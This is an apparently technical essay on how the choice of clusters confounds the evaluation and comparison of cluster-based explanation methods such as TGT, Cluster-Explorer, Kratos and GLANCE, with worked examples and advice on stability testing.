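A method can go from complete failure to a perfect score on just nine points. The points are 0, 4 and 5, plus a neighbour 0.1 to either side of each. The map leaves every point where it is, and the tolerance is a distance of 0.15.

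With two groups, the three points near 0 form the first group and the other six form the second. With three groups, each cluster of three points is its own group. The table compares the difference between group means with a method that moves from one group's medoid to another's. A group's medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The rows for three groups describe the move from the first group to the second.

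| Grouping | Method | Translation | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Means | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | Medoids | 4.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three groups | Means | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three groups | Medoids | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With two groups, the mean of the larger group is 4.5, where there are no points. Using the mean, the translation moves the first group to 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6, all at least 0.3 from the nearest targets, 4.1 and 4.9. A medoid is always an actual point, and here 4.1 and 4.9 tie. Choosing 4.1 moves the first group to 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, which are all close to a target, but none is near the three points around 5, so coverage is 0.5. Choosing 4.9 gives the same scores. With three groups, the means and medoids are the same, so both methods give the same result.

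An analyst who used two groups would conclude that medoids are much better, while one who used three would see no difference. Both would be right about their own grouping, because the medoid method has an advantage when a group has a hole in the middle, and merging two separate groups creates such a hole.

TGT itself has the same problem with two groups. Its translation is 4.5 − λ/2, so at λ = 0 it scores 0 on both correctness and coverage. At λ = 1, it moves the points by 4, which gives a correctness of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. The penalty is supposed to make explanations sparse, but with only one feature it only shortens the move, which at λ = 1 happens to end at one of the two clusters. With three groups, λ = 0 is best. Reijnaers and colleagues try eleven values of λ between 0 and 5 and keep the best result, so this tuning would partly hide how poorly the two-group explanation fits the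 data.

A larger tolerance of 0.5 hides it completely, because moving by 4.5 then scores 1 on both measures. Checking each group against itself doesn't reveal the problem with the smaller tolerance either, because every point has a neighbour in its own group only 0.1 away, whichever grouping the analyst uses.

More flexible explanations depend less on where the analyst draws the boundary. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) moves all inputs in a group in the same direction but lets each move its own distance. Some points near 0 could then move to 4 and others to 5 without anyone splitting the second group. The result is a range of distances instead of a single number, which is still fairly easy to interpret, according to the paper. Reijnaers and colleagues suggest multiplying features as well as adding to them, as in "if your monthly income had been twice as big". Multiplying would allow a group's spread to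 change.

### Small groups in the average

Plumb and colleagues average correctness and coverage over pairs of groups, so every pair counts equally, however many points it involves. In their Heart Disease data, three of the eight groups together hold only 23 of the 302 points, or about 8%. Eight groups form 28 pairs, and 18 of these include at least one of the three small groups, so those groups affect 64% of the pairs in the average.

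The small groups have fewer than eight points each on average, so one point without a match changes a group's score by about 13 percentage points. They may also strongly influence the explanations. Reijnaers and colleagues describe a fitting procedure that repeatedly picks two groups at random and adjusts their vectors. If every pair is equally likely, 64% of these steps involve a small group.

Suppose there are five large groups and three small ones, and that a pair scores 1 if both groups are large and 0.5 otherwise. The average score is 0.68. Merging the three small groups into one raises the average to 0.83 if the merged group's pairs still score 0.5, because only 5 of the 15 remaining pairs include a small group. Dropping the small groups raises it to 1. The explanations between the large groups are equally good in all three cases.

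Weighting each pair by the product of its group sizes largely removes this effect. If the five large groups were equal in size, pairs with a small group would have about 17% of the weight, and the average would be 0.91 both before and after the merger. But it also makes a complete failure on a small group hard to see, and it can't correct for changes within a pair, such as the drop from 1 to 0 in the one-dimensional example.

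### Did anyone change only the groups?

Plumb and colleagues tested the robustness of TGT by adding a group and by retraining the representation. In neither test did they divide the same points in the same representation into different groups. The tests therefore can't show how much an explanation, or its score, depends on where the analyst drew the boundaries between groups.

Plumb and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the representation does. This is reasonable because TGT is supposed to explain how a particular model arranges the data, and a retrained model may arrange it differently. But the argument doesn't cover a change of groups on an unchanged map, where any difference in the explanation comes from the analyst's choice of groups. The new explanation can still be useful as an answer to a different question, such as what separates A from B and C together.

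The replication by Reijnaers and colleagues comes closer to testing this. With the original models and hand-picked groups, they got identical results. When they retrained the models, the maps changed slightly, as did the groups they picked by hand, and coverage on Iris fell from 0.833 to 0.66. They attribute the fall to the different organisation of the clusters, but the map and the groups changed together, so the replication doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping either.

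They also wrote a version of TGT that finds the groups with k-means, and applied it to several kinds of map. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is the type of network Plumb and colleagues used. PCA is linear, Isomap is designed to preserve distances along a curved surface, and locally linear embedding (LLE) preserves local neighbourhoods. The table shows average correctness and 1 divided by the number of groups.

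| Data set | Groups | 1 / groups | VAE | PCA | Isomap | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Iris | 3 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Heart Disease | 8 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Seeds | 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Glass | 7 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Reijnaers and colleagues conclude that TGT relies heavily on the shape and variance of the clusters. Their results fit this, especially for Isomap and LLE, which often bend the data into curved bands that a translation can't align. But changing the map also changes the k-means groups, and the researchers rescaled the maps to a common variance, so the table doesn't show the effect of the groups alone.

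Some low scores may have another cause. When the map is linear, as with PCA, translating one group by the difference between the two groups' means always moves its centre exactly onto the other's. A score of 0.40 for Wine with PCA therefore suggests that either the groups have very different spreads or the optimiser failed to find a good translation.

The averages also seem to include each group's match with itself, which is nearly perfect whatever the explanation. No score in the table is below 1 divided by the number of groups, which is the score if every group matches only itself. If self-matches are included, the lowest score one can expect depends on the number of groups. Wine with PCA (0.40) scores higher than Glass with the VAE (0.33), but without self-matches it would score lower, at about 0.10 compared with 0.22.

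### Completeness rises with the number of clusters

If one measures completeness by predicting each cluster's most common output and testing on the same points, splitting a cluster can never lower the score. When every point is its own cluster, completeness is perfect.

Using more clusters raises the score even when the groups are random. Suppose a coin toss decides the output for each of 100 points, and the analyst divides the points into equal clusters at random. Predicting each cluster's most common output is correct for about 56% of the points on average with two clusters, 62% with ten, and 75% with fifty.

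Testing on new points removes this effect, because the majority output in a random pair doesn't help predict the output for a new point. Real clusters can still score higher with a larger k. For example, suppose there are ten evenly spaced points from 1 to 10, and the model's output changes between 4 and 5. K-means with k = 2 puts 1–5 together and gets nine of the ten outputs right. With k = 5, it forms five pairs of neighbours and gets all ten right, although the points have no natural groups. GCExplainer's higher completeness with ten clusters than with five may therefore come partly from the finer division.

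A common correction subtracts the accuracy of guessing. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, discuss a version from ConceptSHAP, a method that searches for concepts with high completeness:

(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

This corrects for the number of classes but not for the number of clusters. In the coin-toss example, guessing is right half the time, so the random pairs would still have a completeness of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Replacing the accuracy of guessing with the accuracy of random groups of the same sizes lowers the completeness to 0.

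The method that turns concepts into predictions can also inflate the score. Kumar and Ahuja used an image classifier with about 100 classes to test several measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the classifier's own final-layer weights as concepts, and the worst used random directions with random importance scores. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network, with about a million parameters, to reconstruct the classifier's internal representation from the concepts. When this network was trained with its original objective, its reconstructions reproduced the classifier's top prediction for 97.6% of images with the random concepts but only 9.0% with the perfect ones.

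The high score for random concepts is expected, since enough random directions preserve most of the information in a representation. The low score for perfect concepts is less expected and may result from a training failure. Either way, the measure can't separate good concepts from bad ones.

Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which multiplies each concept's score by its importance, adds up the results and compares the sums with the classifier's outputs for all classes. SURF passed their test, but it applies only to a network's final layer. Using SURF, they found that HU-MCD was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD, when both used few concepts, but less faithful when both used many.

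### Importance depends on cluster size and overlap

Many importance scores measure how much removing a concept from the images lowers a model's performance. Removing a concept that covers 40% of the pixels will often cause a larger drop than removing one that covers 5%, even if the model doesn't rely on it more. Kumar and Ahuja point out that painting a region grey may not remove a concept cleanly, and that it produces images unlike the model's usual inputs, so the model's response may be hard to interpret. Larger clusters make the images even less like those inputs, because more of each image turns grey. If removing random regions of the same total size lowers performance just as much, the drop isn't evidence that the concept matters.

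Splitting a concept into two clusters can make it seem irrelevant if the model can rely on either one alone. Both clusters then have importance scores of zero, so adding the scores doesn't help. The analyst has to remove both clusters together to measure the concept's importance.

Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP uses, handle this case better. They average a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts can be added. If the whole concept adds 20 points of accuracy, whichever half is added first contributes all 20 and the other contributes nothing. Each half comes first in half the orders, so each scores 10 and the sum is still 20. Ranking concepts by their individual scores is still misleading, though, because each half scores only half as much as the whole concept.

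Duplicate clusters cause a different problem for methods that add up contributions, such as SURF. If two clusters have the same direction and both keep the original concept's full importance, the sum counts the concept twice. SURF would then show a larger error, and halving the two importance scores would remove the increase.

### Rules for small and numerous clusters

Another kind of explanation describes each cluster with a rule, such as "age above 50 and income below 30,000". *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) scores rules on three criteria. Rule coverage, which differs from TGT's coverage, is the share of the cluster's points that satisfy the rule. Separation error reflects how often points from other clusters satisfy the rule, and conciseness is higher for shorter rules. Cluster-Explorer searches for combinations of conditions that many of the cluster's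 points satisfy and discards those with a high separation error. It then keeps the rules that no other rule beats on all three criteria.

Cluster size can greatly change the separation error. Suppose there are 1,000 points, and a rule matches 90% of a cluster and 2% of all other points. If the cluster has 500 points, the rule matches 450 of them and 10 others, so about 2% of its matches are wrong. If the cluster has 20 points, the rule matches 18 of them and about 20 others, so more than half of its matches are wrong. Dividing the wrong matches by the number of points outside the cluster gives 2% in both cases, which hides how unreliable the rule is for the small cluster. Readers therefore need to know which denominator the score uses.

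More clusters also tend to require longer rules. When k-means splits the points from 1 to 10 into two groups, each group needs only one condition, such as "above 5.5". With three groups, the middle one needs both a lower and an upper limit.

The Cluster-Explorer experiments used the silhouette score to filter out poor clusterings before comparing methods. Compact, well-separated clusters are easier to describe with short rules, so the methods may score lower on unfiltered clusterings.

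### Scores for each group

Averages can hide large differences between groups. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) studies explanations of how one data set differs from another. The standard method it examines divides the first data set into K clusters and moves each one towards the second. The paper scores the result overall and for groups that the researchers specified separately. The worst group's score was up to 32% lower than the overall score. Taking the groups into account when searching for the explanation raised the worst group's score by up to 20%. The overall score fell slightly on three data sets and rose on the fourth.

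Separately specified groups, such as patients from different hospitals, also stay the same when the clustering changes, so an analyst can compare explanations based on five clusters with those based on ten. The comparison is harder when the reported groups are the clusters themselves, because the worst of ten scores tends to be lower than the worst of five even if the explanations are equally good, especially when some clusters are small. Listing each group's size next to its score helps readers judge whether a low score could come from one or two data points.

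### Random groups can score perfectly

A random grouping is a useful baseline for completeness because it should score badly, but it can score well on correctness and coverage. One way to split the nine points from the one-dimensional example puts 0, 4 and 5 in one group and their six neighbours in the other. Both groups have a mean of 3, so the translation, which is the difference between the means, is zero. Every point already lies within 0.1 of a point in the other group, so correctness and coverage are both 1.

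The explanation is accurate because one group needs no change to become the other. But these groups would look better in a table of scores than the natural split into points near 0 and the rest. Larger random groups behave similarly because they tend to overlap and have nearly equal means.

A translation of zero for every pair scores 1 on the interleaved groups, so the explanation adds nothing to the score there. On the three natural groups it scores 0, so the whole score comes from the explanation's translations.

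## Comparing explanation methods fairly

The one-dimensional example showed that the choice of clusters can change which explanation method performs best. In a fixed-cluster comparison, every method explains the same clusters, while in a pipeline comparison, each method forms its own clusters, often in its own latent space, and explains those.

A fixed-cluster comparison can support the claim that one explainer describes given clusters better than another. A pipeline comparison tests the clustering and the explainer together, so it can support the claim that one package gives better results from raw data than another. Researchers who credit the explainer with that gain may be wrong, because the winning package's clusters may have been easier to describe, and the scores alone can't separate the two causes.

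### Explainers on the same clusters

*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* tests every explainer on the same 98 clusterings. Ofek and Somech, who developed Cluster-Explorer, built 16 clustering pipelines from different combinations of scaling, PCA and five algorithms, including k-means and DBSCAN. They ran the pipelines on 19 data sets and dropped clusterings with a silhouette score below 0.1, which left 98 of the original 304.

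A rule's quality score is the average of three quantities: its coverage, one minus its separation error, and its conciseness, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions. A method's score is the quality score of its best rule for each cluster, averaged over clusters. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84. SkopeRules, which extracts rules from a random forest, scored 0.72, and a plain decision tree scored 0.58. Anchors and SHAP, two methods for explaining individual predictions, scored 0.35 and 0.32.

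Because the clusters were the same, the gap of 0.12 between Cluster-Explorer and SkopeRules must come from the explainers. The separate criteria show where it arises:

| Method | Rule coverage | Separation error | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| SkopeRules | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Conciseness accounts for about 0.11 of the gap, and the other two criteria together for about 0.03. These add up to slightly more than the gap, probably because the table takes the best rule separately for each criterion. A conciseness of 0.51 corresponds to about two conditions per rule, so a reader who doesn't mind a second condition would see little difference between the two methods. Cluster-Explorer also searches for rules that do well on these same three criteria, so the score favours it.

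The low scores for SHAP and Anchors need to be interpreted more cautiously because neither method describes clusters. SHAP gives each feature value a share of the credit for one prediction, and Anchors finds a rule that is enough to keep one prediction the same. Ofek and Somech trained a classifier to predict the cluster labels, applied both methods to it, and converted the output into cluster rules. For SHAP, they cut each feature into intervals and joined the intervals with the highest average credit into a rule. For Anchors, they returned 20 rules for individual points in each cluster, but a rule that explains one point may not cover the whole cluster. The scores show that these conversions produce poor cluster rules, and a different conversion might do better.

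In a small user study, twelve people with a background in computer science rated explanations of 12 clustering results from three data sets on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which method had produced them. There were 36 evaluations in total, three per clustering result. Cluster-Explorer averaged 5.92, SkopeRules 3.71 and the decision tree 3.42, while showing the point nearest the cluster's mean averaged 1.7. The participants also saw each rule's coverage and separation error, so their ratings are only partly independent of the quality score. The ratings still suggest that people care about things the score doesn't measure, since SkopeRules and the decision tree received similar ratings despite a gap of 0.14 in quality.

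The same experiments show how misleading a pipeline comparison could have been. Cluster-Explorer scored 0.91 on k-means clusters and 0.77 on affinity propagation clusters, a difference larger than its lead over SkopeRules. On artificial data with 70 clusters, its average fell to 0.59, compared with 0.43 for SkopeRules. Comparing that 0.59 with the 0.72 that SkopeRules scored on the main set of clusterings would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

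### A joined pipeline tested on shared clusters

A method that combines clustering and explanation can still go through a fixed-cluster test. *ACE* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Clustering Explanation, which is unrelated to the concept method with the same acronym in earlier sections. Biologists usually compress the gene measurements, cluster the cells and look for marker genes in separate steps. Lu and colleagues connect these steps so that they can trace a cell's cluster back to its genes.

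An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, turns each cell into a short vector. K-means clusters these vectors. Lu and colleagues then express the k-means result as a small neural network, using the construction by Kauffmann and colleagues, and attach it to the autoencoder. To explain how cluster s differs from cluster t, they look for the change δ to the gene measurements x that minimises

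‖δ‖₁ + λ max(0, α + m_s(x + δ) − m_t(x + δ)).

Here m_s and m_t measure the evidence that the changed cell belongs to s or to t. The first term keeps the change small and sparse, and the second becomes zero once the evidence for t exceeds the evidence for s by the margin α. The genes that change most rank highest.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with six others. They gave every method the true groups for simulated cells and, for 2,638 real blood cells, the clusters that k-means had found in the autoencoder's space. They then trained a classifier to recognise each cluster from its top-ranked genes alone. When the classifier used few genes, their method was among the best, but DESeq2, a standard statistical test that examines one gene at a time, did better. On the simulated data with added technical noise, their method performed about as well as SHAP and SmoothGrad, which both explained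 the same network.

These results support the claim that the explainer picks informative genes for given clusters. They don't test the main argument for the method, that connecting the three steps improves the result, because that would require a comparison with a version that keeps the steps separate. The clusters also came from the method's own latent space. According to Lu and colleagues, Transitive Global Translations, one of the six competing methods, requires a linear map, so it had to explain clusters from a space it could not use.

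For CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell, no gene was among the top 18 for all seven methods. All seven methods explained the same clusters of cells, so the choice of explanation method can change the top genes even when the clustering stays the same.

### Kratos and the use of labels

Zhou, Du and Chaterji (2022) point out in *Kratos* that Lu and colleagues' steps are connected but still have separate objectives. Kratos replaces the compression and the clustering with a single network that learns to predict each cell's type from labelled examples. An explainer then finds the genes that would change the prediction. Because its groups are cell types that someone has already assigned, Kratos does no clustering in the usual sense.

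On the blood-cell data, Zhou and colleagues report gains of 5.62% over Transitive Global Translations and 3.31% over Adversarial Clustering Explanation. The gains are in how well a classifier recognises a cell type from the top 1% of genes, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of the type above a random non-member.

The 3.31% and 5.62% gains come from different designs. For the 3.31%, Zhou and colleagues ran the same three explainers on both pipelines and averaged the gains, which ranged from 2.91% to 3.64%. This reverses a fixed-cluster comparison by holding the explainers constant and changing the groups and the latent space, so it can't show which explainer is better. For the 5.62%, they compared Kratos, with its explainers, against the earlier method, which seems to have kept its own. The groups, the latent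 space and the explainer then all changed together, so the gain can't be divided among them.

Even the cleaner comparison doesn't show that a single objective helps, because Kratos was also trained on the cell-type labels and the other pipeline wasn't. Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier methods use the labels implicitly, but the agreement between groups and labels suggests that Kratos uses them much more. The ARI was 0.85 for Kratos, 0.76 for Transitive Global Translations and 0.52 for Adversarial Clustering Explanation, and training on the labels should raise this score.

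The AUROC also depends on which labels the final classifier had to predict. The description suggests that it predicted cell types in every case. If so, the genes from Lu and colleagues' method were tested on a task they were not chosen for, since they were meant to distinguish that method's own clusters, which only partly match the cell types. If the classifier instead predicted each pipeline's own groups, the pipelines were tested on different tasks, and one may have been easier.

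Zhou and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem because it has known causal genes. They examined the 20 top genes for each of five cell types, 100 places in all:

| Genes among the 100 top places | Kratos | Adversarial Clustering Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 45 | 44 |
| Dependent on causal genes | 54 | 30 |
| Noise | 1 | 26 |

Kratos found almost no extra causal genes, but it avoided nearly all the noise. This is an advantage whatever the clusters look like, though it may come from the labels. Lu and colleagues gave the true groups to every method in their own simulation, and their method can accept them by using each group's average as its centre. If Zhou and colleagues had done the same, the labels could not have explained any remaining gap. Analysts without cell-type labels can't use Kratos at all, so the comparison is irrelevant to them.

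### Group counterfactuals with different numbers of groups

A group counterfactual is a change that would reverse a model's decision for many people at once. For instance, a bank could tell one group of rejected applicants to reduce their card debt and another to close some accounts. With more groups, the advice can fit each person more closely, so the changes can be smaller. A method that forms more groups therefore has an advantage on distance, which measures the size of the changes, but its explanation is longer.

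*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) compared four such methods on the same data and classifiers, but each method formed its own groups. The table shows results for two of the six data sets, HELOC (applications for home-equity credit) and Wine (chemical measurements of 178 wines). EA is a two-stage method by Artelt and Gregoriades, and GLANCE and T-CREx are discussed below. Distance is the average size of the change.

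| Method | HELOC: groups | HELOC: distance | Wine: groups | Wine: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | 4.6 | 1.90 | 1 | 1.40 |
| GLANCE | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Furman and colleagues | 17 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.81 |
| T-CREx | 27 | 0.07 | 15 | 0.09 |

On HELOC, ranking the methods by distance gives the same order as ranking them by number of groups, so the differences in distance may reflect better methods, finer groups or both. The number of groups varied even more on a set of handwritten digits. T-CREx produced 91 groups on average, EA and GLANCE 4 each, and Furman and colleagues' own method 2.8.

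The number of groups can't explain the whole difference between the methods. On the artificial data set Blobs, T-CREx had an average distance of 0.01 with only 2.4 groups, while EA had 1.00 with 3.6. But 0.01 is suspiciously low, since a well-known method that searches for a small change for each point separately averaged 0.23 on the same data. A shared rule should hardly give distances 23 times smaller than individually fitted changes do, which suggests that the distances don't measure quite the same thing.

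"Group" also means different things in different methods. Like GLOBE-CE, Furman and colleagues' method gives each group a common direction and lets each member move its own distance. It starts with one direction per point and uses a penalty to reduce the number of directions. GLANCE gives everyone in a group the same change. T-CREx, from *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), describes changes as rules and grows a decision tree until every leaf contains only cases with the same best rule. The leaves are the groups, so the model and the data determine how many there are. One group with flexible distances can hold more information than one group with a fixed change, and the number of groups doesn't reflect this difference.

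Furman and colleagues criticise methods with separate clustering and explanation steps because the results depend on the clustering settings. The criticism is fair, but the number of groups in their own method also depends on a setting, the weight of the penalty. In a further experiment, they found that more groups made the changed points more realistic, until the improvement levelled off. A comparison at one number of groups per method can't show whether GLANCE would have matched their method on HELOC with 17 groups instead of 10.

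### Fixing the size of the explanation

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) compared methods more carefully in *GLANCE*. They limited every method to four different changes, which they call actions, and repeated the tests with a limit of eight. They used the same data, models and cost measure throughout, but let each method group people in its own way. This still compares whole pipelines, but no method can win by giving a longer explanation.

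The main algorithm, C-GLANCE, starts with many small clusters of similar people and generates several possible actions for each. It then merges clusters whose people or actions are similar until the permitted number remains, and keeps the most effective action for each remaining cluster. C-GLANCE was tested against five other methods on five data sets and three types of model. In 39 of 72 comparisons, it did at least as well as the other method on both effectiveness and cost, and better on at least one. The other method did so in one comparison. In the remaining 32, each method was better on one measure.

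A limit on the number of actions can change which method has the lower average cost. With a limit of four actions and a neural network as the model, GLOBE-CE and C-GLANCE both found an effective action for everyone in COMPAS, a data set about the risk that defendants will reoffend. C-GLANCE's average cost was 2.34 and GLOBE-CE's was 4.54. Without the limit, GLOBE-CE's cost fell to 1.11, but it used 186 actions on average. C-GLANCE is therefore better for a reader who wants four actions, but not for one who only wants low costs.

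How to count actions is also debatable. Kavouras and colleagues count each of GLOBE-CE's distances as a separate action, but one could reasonably describe the 186 actions as a few directions with a range of distances. More actions also don't always lower the cost. On census data with logistic regression, GLOBE-CE needed 545 actions to reach a cost of 1.20, while C-GLANCE reached 1.04 with four.

Effectiveness needs the same treatment, because Kavouras and colleagues average the cost only over people whose decision changes. A method that helps only the easy cases can therefore have a low average cost. On the census data with a neural network, Fast AReS had a cost of 1.0 but helped only 12% of people, while C-GLANCE helped everyone at a cost of 4.6. When Kavouras and colleagues lowered C-GLANCE's target, it helped 27% at a cost of 0.66, which makes Fast AReS look worse on both measures. However,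 in this follow-up experiment C-GLANCE also helped everyone at a cost of 1.73 rather than 4.6, so the target can't have been the only thing that changed.

A safer comparison varies the number of groups for every method and plots cost against that number, with effectiveness held fixed. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, the number of groups doesn't affect which method has the lowest cost. If the curves cross, the reader has to decide how long an explanation can be before choosing a method.

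### Benchmarks for clusters of errors

Some pipelines look for groups of inputs that a model tends to get wrong, such as photographs of dogs indoors. The clusters are the output of these pipelines, so holding them fixed would leave nothing to compare. Researchers instead train models to fail on groups they have chosen, then check which pipelines find those groups.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, created 1,235 such tests with photographs, medical images and time series. Their method, also called Domino, clusters image embeddings together with the true labels and the model's predictions. It found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced SpotCheck, which plants groups in synthetic images. They used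 it to compare their own method, PlaneSpot, with Domino and others. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional map of the model's representations together with the model's confidence.

The benchmarks differ in what counts as finding a group. Domino measures the share of a cluster's highest-ranked images that belong to the planted group. SpotCheck also requires the matching clusters to cover enough of the planted group together. Suppose a planted group has 200 images and a method returns a cluster of ten, all from that group. The cluster is perfectly precise but covers only 5% of the group. Those ten images may be enough to show an engineer what is going wrong, but an engineer who relied on the cluster's size would badly underestimate how often it happens.

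Tuning can distort these comparisons as much as the choice of clusters. Developers know their own method best and may try dozens of settings for it while leaving the others at their defaults. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues tuned every method on separate synthetic data before the main test. Ideally, each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts. Tuning with planted groups still gives every method help that users won't have, because users don't know which errors they are looking for.

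Which method scores better can depend on how many top-ranked clusters are counted. Suppose there are three planted groups, and method C ranks the matching clusters 1st, 2nd and 9th, while method D ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th. C finds two groups and D finds one if the top three clusters are counted, but D finds all three and C still finds two if the top five are counted.

| Clusters inspected | Found by C | Found by D |
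|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |

Researchers should set the number of clusters before they see the results, based on how many a user would realistically inspect. Otherwise they can pick whichever number favours their method. A method also loses places in the ranking when it splits one planted group over several clusters.

### Every explainer on every clustering

A single fixed clustering removes the confounding but may happen to suit one method. A crossed design applies every explainer to every clustering, as Ofek and Somech did, and compares the scores within each clustering. The scores below are invented:

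| | Clustering 1 | Clustering 2 | Clustering 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.733 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.757 |
| A minus B | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.023 |

Method A scores higher on the first clustering, but B scores higher on the other two and on average. If a paper reported only the first clustering, its scores of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B would be correct, but readers would conclude that A is better and couldn't know that B scores higher on the other two.

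Comparing A's score on its best clustering with B's score on a different one is even more misleading. If B's developers had published their method with clustering 3, A would seem to lead by 0.90 to 0.72, but B is ahead by 0.02 when both use clustering 3. Comparing each method's best score doesn't help either, because A still wins by 0.10. This procedure favors methods whose scores vary a lot, and A's scores span 0.30, compared with 0.08 for B. Researchers should therefore choose the clusterings in advance and include each method's usual one.

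The paired differences in the last row are more informative than the two averages. Some clusterings are harder to explain than others for any method, and subtracting one method's score from the other's on the same clustering removes this shared difficulty. Here the standard error of the average difference is about 0.07 with pairing and 0.09 without it.

Even so, an average difference of −0.023 with a standard error of 0.07 is no evidence that B is better. If the differences kept the same average and spread, the average would reach two standard errors only with about 115 independent data sets. Judging by the three clusterings, A seems to depend more on the clustering than B does, which may matter more to a user than a small difference in averages.

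Several clusterings of the same data are not independent. Ofek and Somech's 98 clusterings come from at most 19 data sets, and k-means with and without PCA may well give nearly the same groups. A confidence interval that treats all 98 as independent will probably be too narrow. One can instead average the differences between methods within each data set, then calculate the interval from those averages.

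Comparisons should also report the number of failures alongside the scores. In Kavouras and colleagues' experiments, a method called CET had found no solution for the census data after 20 hours with any of the three models. They left these cases out, so there were 72 comparisons instead of 75. This is reasonable when comparing costs, since a failed run has no cost. But a method that often fails could then look good on the easy cases that remain.

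### Methods built for their own clusters

Developers of a combined pipeline can object that a crossed design is unfair, because they designed the explainer for a particular kind of cluster and no user would run it on any other. The objection has some merit. Lu and colleagues' explainer represents each cluster by its centre. Suppose DBSCAN finds a compact cluster surrounded by a ring-shaped one with the same centre. The explainer can't distinguish the two, so its explanation will be useless. This result shows that the explainer doesn't suit DBSCAN, but it is little evidence of how well the complete pipeline works.

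C-GLANCE would have a similar disadvantage if it were given ready-made clusters, because it would lose the part of the method that is supposed to make it good. It normally groups people partly by which actions would help them. Kavouras and colleagues argue that clusters based on features alone force a compromise between cost and effectiveness.

On the other hand, developers can't use this argument to avoid fixed clusters and then claim that their explainer is better. The solution is to report both comparisons. The complete pipelines compete with their own clusters, and the explainers also compete on each other's. For the scores to be comparable across clusterings, they have to measure something outside the clusters, such as the share of known causal genes that a method finds. These numbers are again invented:

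| Share of causal genes found | A's clusters | B's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Explainer B | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Pipeline A scores 0.80 and pipeline B scores 0.65, so a user choosing between the complete pipelines should take A. But each explainer scores 0.10 higher than the other on its own clusters, and both have the same average across the two sets of clusters. A's lead comes from its clusters, which raise the explainers' average score from 0.60 to 0.75. Someone who already uses explainer B could keep it and switch to A's clusters, raising the score from 0.65 to 0.70, an option that comparing only the complete pipelines would not reveal.

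Some methods can't be tested in every cell of the table. T-CREx forms its groups while searching for rules, so it has no separate clustering step and no obvious way to use groups from another method. It can still be compared with other methods as a whole pipeline, using a common target and the same number of groups. Better results would support using T-CREx as a whole, but they wouldn't show whether the rules or the groups were responsible.

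## Testing and reporting stability

Even a fair comparison between methods uses clusters from particular runs. Another random seed or another sample might have given different clusters and a different explanation. An analyst can test for this in five steps:

1. State the question and the conclusion to be tested.
2. Fix a defensible range of algorithms and settings in advance.
3. Rerun the analysis on resampled data and with different seeds.
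4. Match the clusters across runs.
5. Measure the agreement of the clusters, the explanations and the conclusion separately.

### The conclusion and the range of settings

A conclusion should be specific enough to check in every clustering run. Suppose a bank's analyst clusters loan applications that a model wrongly rejected. The analyst can check in each run whether debt is among the three most important features in the largest cluster, but a claim like "the clusters are meaningful" is too vague to check.

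The range of clustering settings tested should contain the choices a competent analyst could have made for this question, such as k-means and Ward's linkage with 8 to 15 clusters. A range that is too narrow makes almost any explanation look stable. One that includes unsuitable settings, such as single linkage on data with many outliers, makes a good explanation look unstable. An analyst who sets the range after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the explanation looks stable.

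It also helps to test each algorithm by itself before comparing it with others. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that different explanation methods should agree, but that each method must first give consistent results on its own. They don't consider agreement enough, because all the methods could give the same wrong explanation.

### Rerunning the analysis

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, lists several ways to vary the data. One can draw random subsets, sample points with replacement, add noise to the points, or project them onto random directions. Large changes can destroy the structure that the analyst is looking for, while tiny ones give the same clusters every time. She notes that it is hard to say in practice how much change is right, so analysts should report how much they used. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data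 share about 64% of all the points.

Resampling can also leave a cluster with fewer points than the minimum cluster size. For example, the 30 watermarked images from earlier can form a cluster if the minimum size is 20, but a random half of the data contains only about 15 of them. The test itself then makes the cluster disappear, unless the analyst scales the minimum size with the sample.

Varying one factor at a time shows where instability comes from. The analyst can first change the seed while keeping the data fixed, then resample the data and keep the best of many starts for each sample, and then change the algorithm or k. More starts may solve the problem if the clusters change only with the seed, but if they change with the sample, the analyst may need more data or a more modest conclusion.

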